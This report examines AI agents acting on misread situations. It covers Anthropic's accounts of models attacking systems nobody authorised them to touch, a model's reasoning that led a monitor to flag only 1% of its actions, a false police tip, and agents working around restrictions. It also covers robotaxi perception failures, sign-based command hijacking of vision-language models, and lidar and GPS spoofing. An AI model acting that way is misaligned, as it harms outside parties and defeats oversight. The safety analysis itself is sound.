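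Opus 4.7 was reckless about permission. When asked during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had. Adding a record showing that the business was years old only reduced the share of replays in which the model engaged with the site from 69% to 67%. A notice on the system forbidding access cut that share to 23%, mostly just reading, and an instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Better judgement about whether the company was real would not have prevented this attack, because the model already knew that it was.

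The internal model stopped in the original run, but in replays from the same point it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In Anthropic's tests, a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The other two models studied in depth showed the same pattern, which resembles how desktop agents in BLIND-ACT continued despite contrary signs.

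The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to accidental misinformation that the model believed. This explains how Mythos 5's mistake began, but not why the model continued when it had reason to doubt what it had been told. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words picked up signs that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called it simulated. Anthropic considers this inconclusive evidence of what the model believed, because the tools can invent explanations.

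### How often other models do the same

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the Mythos 5 exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outside system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12%.

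These percentages don't estimate how often the models would attack a real company, because an automated tester was trying to provoke harmful behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar situations arise in ordinary use. The systems were also fake, so a model that called them fake was right. The two newer models acted harmfully only after saying that their environment was simulated. In 24% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people it encountered were bots or actors.

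A model's mistaken reasoning can also mislead the software that monitors it. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

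### Test tasks on live websites

In October 2026, Anthropic reported another group of unintended actions, this time on ordinary websites. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip through the form. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude claimed in the tip to remember seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

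The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as saying the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Police found that the tip had been marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic had taken more than two months to detect and report it.

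Anthropic's preliminary view is that Haiku 4.5 was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. If so, the model confused a real submission with an example task when it wrote the tip, but the published details don't show that it thought the police site was fake.

In another test, an unreleased model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that several times, when the copy failed to open or the model accidentally closed it, the model submitted the form on the real government website. Haiku 4.5 made a different mistake in a test that required it to stop before the final step. It submitted forms because it expected one more confirmation page.

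Anthropic attributes most of the cases in the October report to what it calls "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. It says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

### Why a small chance should be enough to stop

At action 81, researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less, which still did not justify going ahead.

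Let p be the probability that the system is real, H the harm if it is, and B the benefit of completing the action if it is only a test. Going ahead makes sense only if

(1 − p) × B > p × H

Suppose a completed test is worth $100, and an attack on a real company would cost $100,000 to clean up. These are invented figures, but a large gap between the two is realistic. At p = 5%, the expected benefit is 0.95 × $100 = $95, and the expected harm is 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000. At p = 1%, they are $99 and $1,000. The two sides are equal when

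p = B / (B + H) = 100 / 100,100 ≈ 0.1%

So the agent would need to be about 99.9% sure that the system was fake. If it went ahead in 1,000 cases, each with a 1% chance that the system was real, it would attack about ten real systems.

An agent that stopped at every slight doubt would be of little use in a security test. Reading a public page does little harm even if the page is real, so the agent can continue. It also matters whether the system's owner has agreed to the attack. The agent should stop when an action would seriously damage a real system and nobody has clearly authorised it.

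Training can make a model more likely to stop when a task is impossible. Anthropic left some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. A version trained with a wider set of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

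The wording of the instructions matters too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone accidentally leaves the connection open, the instruction not to use it still applies, whereas the claim that there is no access becomes false and gives the agent a reason to think that any website it reaches must be simulated. It also advises them to list the permitted targets and confirm that the task can be solved. In at least three of the four incidents, the model went looking elsewhere after failing to reach or break into its intended target.

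## Vehicles and robots that act on a misread scene

A web page reaches an agent with its buttons drawn and its prices written out. A car or a robot receives only brightness values, laser echoes and radar returns, many times a second, and its software has to work out what is there. It usually does this in stages:

- **Detection** picks out readings that seem to come from one object.
- **Classification** gives the object a label, such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian.
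- **Tracking** matches it with an object from a moment earlier, which reveals its speed and direction.
- **Prediction** estimates where it will be over the next few seconds.

Sensor fusion combines readings from cameras, lidar and radar into an estimate of the scene, which planning software uses to decide how to steer and brake. Engineers call a wrong estimate a perception error, and a bad choice based on a correct estimate a planning error. A better camera may help a car that misses a flooded lane, but not one that detects the water and drives in anyway.

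### Combining a prediction with a reading

Every reading contains some error, so the software weighs each new one against what it already expected. The standard method is the Kalman filter. For a single distance, it works like this:

x = x⁻ + K(z − x⁻)

K = P/(P + R)

Here x⁻ is the predicted distance, z is the new reading and x is the updated estimate. P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the reading. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of typical error.) K, which is between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the reading.

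Suppose a car predicts that the nearest object ahead is 30 metres away, with a variance of 4, and its lidar reports 20 metres, with a variance of 1:

K = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8

x = 30 + 0.8 × (20 − 30) = 22 metres

The estimate moves most of the way to the lidar reading because the lidar is more precise than the prediction. The same formula can combine data from two sensors by using a camera's estimate in place of the prediction.

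If both numbers describe the same object, 22 metres is a sensible compromise. But if there is a parked van at 30 metres and a person has just stepped out at 20, there is nothing at 22. The filter also treats its estimate as more certain, because the variance falls from 4 to 0.8 however far apart the two numbers are.

Rain, exhaust fumes and reflections can produce false readings, so many filters discard any reading too far from the prediction. The difference between prediction and reading should have a standard deviation of √(4 + 1), or about 2.2 metres, so a filter with a limit of three standard deviations accepts differences of up to 6.7 metres. The 20-metre reading is 10 metres off, so the filter rejects it and the estimate stays at 30. The filter does this whether the reading is a glitch or the first reading of a person stepping out.

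A well-designed tracker keeps the rejected reading as a possible new object and waits for later readings to confirm it. If it needs three readings and gets ten a second, the next two take 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels 4 metres. Waiting for more readings prevents more false alarms but leaves less room to brake.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed what the software had concluded at each moment. This table follows NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

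| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
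| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car had one lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its system reported no sensor failures. It detected Herzberg early enough, but whenever her label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It could not tell from a single position which way she was moving, so after most changes it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane, so in neither case did it predict that she would cross the road.

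The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres from the point of collision and travelling at 44.8 mph. Even within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, it could have stopped in roughly 42 metres, but it lost that margin because of the perception error.

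Planning rules then made things worse. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then delayed braking for a full second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no alert during that second. When it ended, the braking the system was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision, and the system was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

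The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In simulations by Volvo that assumed the sensors worked perfectly, Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention, not the software, as the probable cause. Her phone had distracted her from watching the road. The agency listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

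Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as permitted even when the car can't avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

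Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the impact. The errors that made it move off came afterwards. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes three:

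- The car misjudged which part of it had hit the woman and classified the collision as a side impact.
- It lost track of her. Her feet and lower legs were visible in the left-side camera until the car finally stopped, and the software briefly detected them, but it did not classify or track her.
- It misjudged its own position and did not recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

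Fox Business adds that Exponent found no problem with the sensors or the car's maintenance.

The car had wrongly inferred a minor bump from the side, and pulling over is a reasonable response to one. But the planning rule also made little allowance for the inference being wrong. A pedestrian who is directly in front of a car when it hits something, and then disappears from the software's estimate, has probably not walked away. A safer rule would keep the car still until somebody had checked.

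According to Cruise, California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly on the grounds that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Koopman (2024) notes that Cruise dismissed many of its leaders and then cut its workforce by 24%.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has filed several recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, since late 2025 because its cars responded wrongly to something on the road. These recalls usually involve a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive. They cover every car with the affected software, so a recall of 3,000 vehicles doesn't mean that 3,000 cars made the mistake.

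The flood recall concerned a planning error. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car slowed but kept going. Waymo temporarily restricted driving at times and places where faster roads were likely to flood.

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars stopped or slowed down for such buses, then sometimes moved off while the red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software could wrongly treat a waiting car as blocking the bus and move it out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations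 for this, but no collisions.

Waymo finished updating its cars in November 2025, yet violations continued. In an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, a remote human assistant misread the scene. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car correctly stopped and sent the assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

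In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo as saying it had received no citations since March.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in which Waymo cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars on a single day drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes those cases to failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

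Waymo updated the software in June, but the problem returned. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped using freeways across the United States. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents and was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November.

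Another recall that month followed a collision at a junction where police were directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* adds, from Waymo's filing, that the officer had signalled the car to stop, but passing traffic then blocked the car's view. The junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle.

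A car that relies only on its current view, like an agent that relies only on its current screenshot, can't tell a junction with no traffic officer from one where a lorry is hiding the officer. The car has to remember the officer's last signal and treat it as in force until it has evidence that the officer has changed it.

### Tesla in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, and the system now observes the road only through cameras. NHTSA is investigating whether it detects when glare, dust or similar conditions impair the cameras, and whether it then warns the driver in time.

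In March 2026, NHTSA moved its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system to a more advanced stage with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and includes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's records include further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

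Tesla has updated the software that detects poor visibility, but its own analysis found that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. According to NHTSA, Tesla has also said publicly that a new way of processing camera data eliminates the glare problem. NHTSA was still gathering evidence in July, when it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

The Kalman formula shows why a system needs to know when its sensor has become unreliable. In the earlier example, the reading of 20 metres had a variance of 1. Suppose it had come from a camera, and glare had raised the true variance to 16. The correct weight would be

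K = 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2

and the estimate would be 28 metres. Software that still assumed a variance of 1 would calculate 22 metres and be far too confident in the answer. The error can also go the other way, when a dazzled camera reports an empty road and the software gives up a correct estimate of the car ahead.

Radar is much less sensitive to glare than a camera is, so a car with both can notice when they disagree. But extra sensors don't prevent every misreading. The Uber car's cameras, lidar and radar were all working, and its software still never recognised the person it hit as a pedestrian.

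### How often these errors happen

None of these cases gives an error rate, because a rate also depends on how many times something could have gone wrong. Uber's test cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, or about 560,000 miles, but a single death is too little evidence for a reliable rate.

Waymo publishes more data. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), its cars had driven 170 million miles without a human driver by May 2026, and the company calculates that they are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. Rivers cites Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes. Both comparisons are the company's own and depend on matching its trips with human driving on similar roads.

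They also count crashes, but most of the events behind the recalls were not crashes. A car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anyone puts construction workers at risk but doesn't affect the crash rate.

Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, so the 11 closed-lane incidents in autumn 2026 come to about one in every 260,000 trips. This rate understates how often the cars make the error when they encounter a closed freeway lane, because most trips never pass one. A fairer figure would divide the incidents by the number of closed lanes the cars encountered, but the recall reports don't give that number.

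Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports 23 school-bus violations by Waymo cars in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January 2026. Waymo said at the time that its cars safely passed through thousands of school-bus encounters each week across the country. If "thousands" means 2,000, the 32 violations over about 20 weeks of school would be fewer than one in 1,000 encounters. The true rate could be higher, because the violations are from only two cities while the encounters are from every city where Waymo operates.

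The NHTSA documents on Tesla don't give the number of miles driven with FSD in poor visibility, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

A car can hit someone without having misread the scene. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. Blad quotes Waymo as saying that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo's model predicts that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a collision at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

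The child had minor injuries. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the NTSB was still investigating in March. Waymo's comparison puts a hypothetical human driver in "this same situation", so it doesn't show whether 17 mph was slow enough outside a school at drop-off time, which is a question about planning.

### Judging whether a robot's step worked

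A robot that moves objects has to decide after each step whether to continue, much as a software agent has to decide whether to trust a "Saved" message. Suppose the robot reaches for a cup, and its camera then shows the cup behind a closed gripper. The cup may be in the gripper or still on the table behind it. If the robot wrongly concludes that it is holding the cup, it moves an empty gripper to the sink and pours water where the cup should be.

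Some robots use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to make this judgement. Such a model can also fail to notice a success, as InternVL3.5-38B often did in the simulated rooms described earlier. A physical robot that made this mistake might pour more water into a glass it had already filled.

An invented example shows how these errors add up. Suppose a robot's steps succeed 80% of the time. Its model recognises 90% of the successes but also accepts 20% of the failures. Out of 100 attempts, it correctly reports 72 successes and wrongly reports 4, so about 95% of its success reports are true. If the robot reports success on ten steps in a row, the chance that all ten worked is only

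(72/76)^10 ≈ 0.58

A second sensor that measures how far the gripper has closed can help, because a gripper that closes completely isn't holding a cup, whatever the camera shows. Suppose this sensor makes mistakes at the same rates as the model but independently of it, and the robot continues only when both report success. Then the chance that all ten steps worked rises to about 88%, but the robot wrongly rejects about 15 of every 80 successful steps instead of 8. The improvement depends on the two sensors failing for different reasons. A second camera on the same side of the gripper would often be blocked at the same time as the first.

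## Deliberate deception of cameras, lidar and positioning

Glare and rain mislead sensors by accident, but an attacker can mislead them on purpose. In the earlier notation, o = O(s), the attacker can change the state s, for example by putting up a sign that the camera then records accurately. The attacker can also interfere with O, for example by shining a laser into the camera. This second method is called sensor spoofing, which means feeding a sensor a false signal so that it reports something that is not there or misses something that is.

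Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, their survey of attacks on robots. They separate a robot that reads a planted sign correctly and then obeys it from a robot whose sensor reading is false. A better camera may help with the false reading, but it won't stop a robot from obeying a sign it has read correctly.

### Stickers and projections

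The best-known way to deceive a camera is to change how an object looks. For the 2017 paper *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They computed the pattern by optimisation, as for the altered images described earlier, so that it would work from different viewpoints. The software they targeted misread the stop sign as a speed limit sign in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving vehicle.

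That software was only a classifier, but a car also has to detect the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) states its main finding in its title.

Later research tested commercial sign-recognition systems. According to a summary on daily.dev, some published attacks worked up to 100% of the time against a particular function of a particular system, but the results didn't generalise. One reason is that commercial systems store the locations of signs they detect. An attack that hides a stop sign would therefore have to work in nearly every frame, because one correct detection could be enough for the system to store the sign, while a fake sign might need to be detected only briefly.

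An attacker can also deceive a camera without altering the road sign. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker placed on the camera lens. The sticker affects everything in the camera's view, but the attacker needs access to the camera to apply it. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) reports an experiment in which a vehicle mistook projected traffic signs for real ones.

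### Signs that give orders

A sign classifier chooses from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "speed limit 45", so an attacker can at most make it choose the wrong entry. A vision-language model can read any text in view, and that text enters the same sequence as its instructions, as it does when a browser agent reads a web page. An attacker can therefore use a poster to give the model any instruction.

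*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", tested such signs on systems that use OpenAI's GPT-4o or the open model InternVL2.5 to make decisions. The attacker doesn't have the model's weights, but can send the model pictures and knows the instructions the drone or car gives it. A language model proposed short phrases and tried them out. A search program then looked for the combination of phrase and colours that worked on the most pictures.

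The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. For the first three rows, the researchers inserted the sign digitally into pictures they hadn't used to design it. For the last row, they used a printed sign.

| Wrong decision | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a crowded roof for an emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
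| Drone takes an ordinary car for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Car chooses the attacker's manoeuvre | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robot car proceeds towards an obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |

InternVL2.5 often made the wrong decision even when no sign was present, so adding the sign raised its error rate on the driving task by only 18 percentage points.

For the printed test, the researchers attached the sign to a second robot car blocking the first, and took photos with the first car's camera. The 87.8% is the share of photos for which GPT-4o said to proceed, not a collision rate. In a separate simulation, the model's choice determined where a drone landed. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when a sign there said it was safe.

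In one explanation, GPT-4o wrote that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

Wording mattered more than appearance. When GPT-4o was looking for a police car, well-chosen words in plain colours misled it 86.5% of the time, while poorly chosen words never did, even after the researchers tuned the colours. Appearance still mattered in the landing task, where tuning the colours raised the success rate of good wording from 25.5% to 72.8%. Some of these signs contain false claims instead of orders, so a filter that looks for commands could miss a false police label, just as it could miss a fake shop.

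*Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested whether text placed in front of wearable cameras could mislead 12 models. Claude and GPT models were generally harder to mislead than models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but were still vulnerable in several tasks. The text influenced navigation and safety judgements more than it influenced most other tasks.

Simple defences can work well for a robot with a narrow job. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 planted texts on a sorting robot. A warning in the robot's instructions was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model, and a second verification stage was 85% to 100% effective. Masking all text before the picture reached the model was 100% effective.

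A car can't ignore all text, as Waymo's trouble with ramp-closure signs shows. It also can't obey only signs from people it recognizes, because a construction worker it has never encountered may hold one up. Burbano and colleagues conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction suits its situation. One way to apply this would be to let a sign make a car slow down or stop, but never make it ignore an obstacle its sensors have detected.

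### Attacks on robot models

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction directly into a robot's movements, so there may be no written plan for another program to check. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four such models against eight kinds of interference, six aimed at cameras and two at microphones.

Attackers can target different parts of a camera system. A laser can dazzle the sensor, and a projector can add an image to the scene. Many cameras record a picture row by row, so a flickering laser leaves coloured stripes. Electromagnetic interference can change the picture's colours or cut out part of it on its way from the sensor to the computer. Ultrasound can disturb the motion sensor that some cameras use to steady the picture. The camera then corrects for a movement that never happened, which blurs the picture.

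The researchers simulated these effects, then attacked a real robot arm that had to pick up and place a block. The table shows how often one of the models, π0, completed its task. The simulation figures are averages over four sets of tasks under the strongest interference.

| Interference | Simulator | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 10 of 10 |
| Dazzling laser | 52.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Projected image | 91.2% | 1 of 10 |
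| Electromagnetic colour stripes | 93.2% | 6 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic cut in the picture | 76.2% | 0 of 10 |
| Laser colour stripes | 76.1% | 3 of 10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 61.4% | 1 of 10 |

Lu and colleagues describe the simulated and physical results as strongly aligned, but with π0, the projected image had almost no effect in simulation and made the real arm fail nine times out of ten. Ten trials are few, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. However, the real task was different, and the models had trained on only an hour of data from the real arm, which may have made them fragile. In the failed runs, the arm dropped objects, hit things, picked up the wrong item or moved erratically.

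Simulation can also exaggerate how well an attack works. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a study of adversarial patches, explains that clutter, motion blur and perspective make a patch less reliable on a real robot, and that smoothing the arm's movements can offset some wrong decisions. Attacks therefore need to be tested on physical robots, but *AttackVLA* (2025) found that researchers had validated most earlier attacks only in simulation and on a single model, OpenVLA.

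Defences need physical tests too, because simulations can miss their flaws. Lu and colleagues retrained the models on disturbed images. With medium ultrasound blur, OpenVLA's success rose from almost zero to between 8% and 67%, depending on the tasks, and it lost only about 3 points on undisturbed images. They measured this in the simulator, using the same kinds of interference as in training. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), training on varied images seemed to protect a robot model from a spotlight in simulation, but real-world experiments revealed that the model had learned to ignore colour, which would be a serious problem for a robot that has to choose the red block.

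### False and missing lidar returns

Lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of its light pulses. If an attacker's pulse arrives 67 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar records a point 10 metres away, even if nothing is there. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that the sensor registers the false pulse as an echo because it arrives through the same physical channel as a real one.

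An injection attack adds enough false points to a lidar scan to create a ghost object, and the car brakes for it. A removal attack overwrites the real echoes so that an object disappears from the scan, and the car keeps driving towards it. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) investigates how to manipulate lidar output with electromagnetic interference instead of laser light.

Earlier physical tests used stationary or very slow targets up to 15 metres away. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked a lidar on a human-driven car travelling at up to 60 km/h on a private road. They aimed equipment at the car from the roadside, up to 110 metres away, to try to hide a pedestrian. At 60 km/h, the detection software missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. A car needs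 roughly that distance to brake from 60 km/h, not counting reaction time.

Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or code them, mainly to avoid interference from other lidars. Random timing defeats injection attacks that have to predict the scan, but Sato and colleagues developed a removal attack that still worked against coded pulses. At 60 km/h, the attack raised the rate at which the software missed the pedestrian from 30% to 100% when the car was 40 to 50 metres away. It made no measurable difference at 20 to 30 metres, where the software missed the pedestrian 50% of the time with the attack and 51% without it.

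The researchers also attacked a small research vehicle while it drove itself using Autoware.ai, an open-source program. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car. When the attack hid the inflatable car from its lidar, the vehicle drove into it at about 5 km/h. In another test, the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h when it stopped for a ghost wall, and it stayed there until the attack ended.

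No test combined high speed with self-driving software. Sato and colleagues think a high-speed crash is very likely feasible, but acknowledge that companies such as Waymo may have their own defences. Before publishing, they informed self-driving companies that use lidar.

### Counterfeit positioning signals

Satellite positioning relies on the arrival times of radio signals, and a timing error of one microsecond corresponds to a distance error of about 300 metres. Jamming drowns out these weak signals with noise, so the receiver usually has no position to report. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals. Kassas (2026) points out in *From Hormuz to the cockpit* that equipment appears to be working normally when it is spoofed.

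A false position can make a vehicle correct an error that doesn't exist. If a car is in the middle of its lane and false signals shift its calculated position one metre to the left, it may steer one metre to the right.

Self-driving cars usually combine satellite positioning with other sensors, but this doesn't always protect them from false satellite positions. Shen (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested an attack on a production-grade fusion system using six recordings of real sensor data, not a moving car. The attack succeeded at least 97% of the time when the aim was to take the car off the road, and at least 91.3% when it was to send the car the wrong way. The attacker waits until the system relies heavily on the satellite position. This happens when the system's prediction becomes less certain, which increases the weight K that the Kalman formula gives to the new reading. A false position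 that drifts gradually can also stay within the limit for rejecting unusual readings.

Interference with satellite positioning is common outside the laboratory. Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, reports that jamming and spoofing disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships around the Gulf on 28 February 2026, within a day of the first US-Israeli strikes on Iran. Some ships appeared to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. Ships also broadcast their positions to others nearby, and crews use these broadcasts to avoid collisions.

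Aircraft face the same problem. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024. Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* cites a UN estimate that spoofing in civil aviation rose by 500% between January and August 2024. Criminals also use GPS spoofing, as in a theft Kassas describes of two truckloads of tequila worth $1 million.

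These cases involve ships, aircraft and lorries with people in charge, and none of the accounts documents a malicious attack on a commercial robot or self-driving car. That doesn't rule out such attacks, partly because a car tricked into braking for an object that isn't there could look like one with an ordinary false alarm.

### Comparing sensors

The main defence is to compare sensors that an attacker would have to deceive in different ways. If a laser hides a pedestrian from the lidar, the camera may still detect her. If counterfeit signals shift a car's estimated position sideways, its wheel sensors and cameras should show no sideways movement. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) applies this idea to robot arms. The robot's joint sensors show where its arm is, so software can check whether the camera image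 matches. One attack in the study adds a phantom second arm to the image.

The comparison has to happen before the software blends the readings, because a Kalman filter can average away the conflict.

Extra sensors also protect less against attacks than against accidents. If a camera and a lidar each miss a pedestrian 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both will miss her only 0.01% of the time. This calculation doesn't hold when an attacker targets both at once. Sensors of the same type may also share a weakness. According to *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023), a laser spoofer can reach only one lidar, but a specially shaped object may deceive several.

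Several lidars on one car may not help even against a single laser because, as Sato and colleagues note, each area around the car is probably covered by only one of them. The software may also give more weight to one type of sensor. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, describes how hiding an object from lidar can lead to a collision when lidar dominates the sensor fusion. Comparing sensors does not help against a command printed on a sign, because the sign is really there and every camera will capture the same words.

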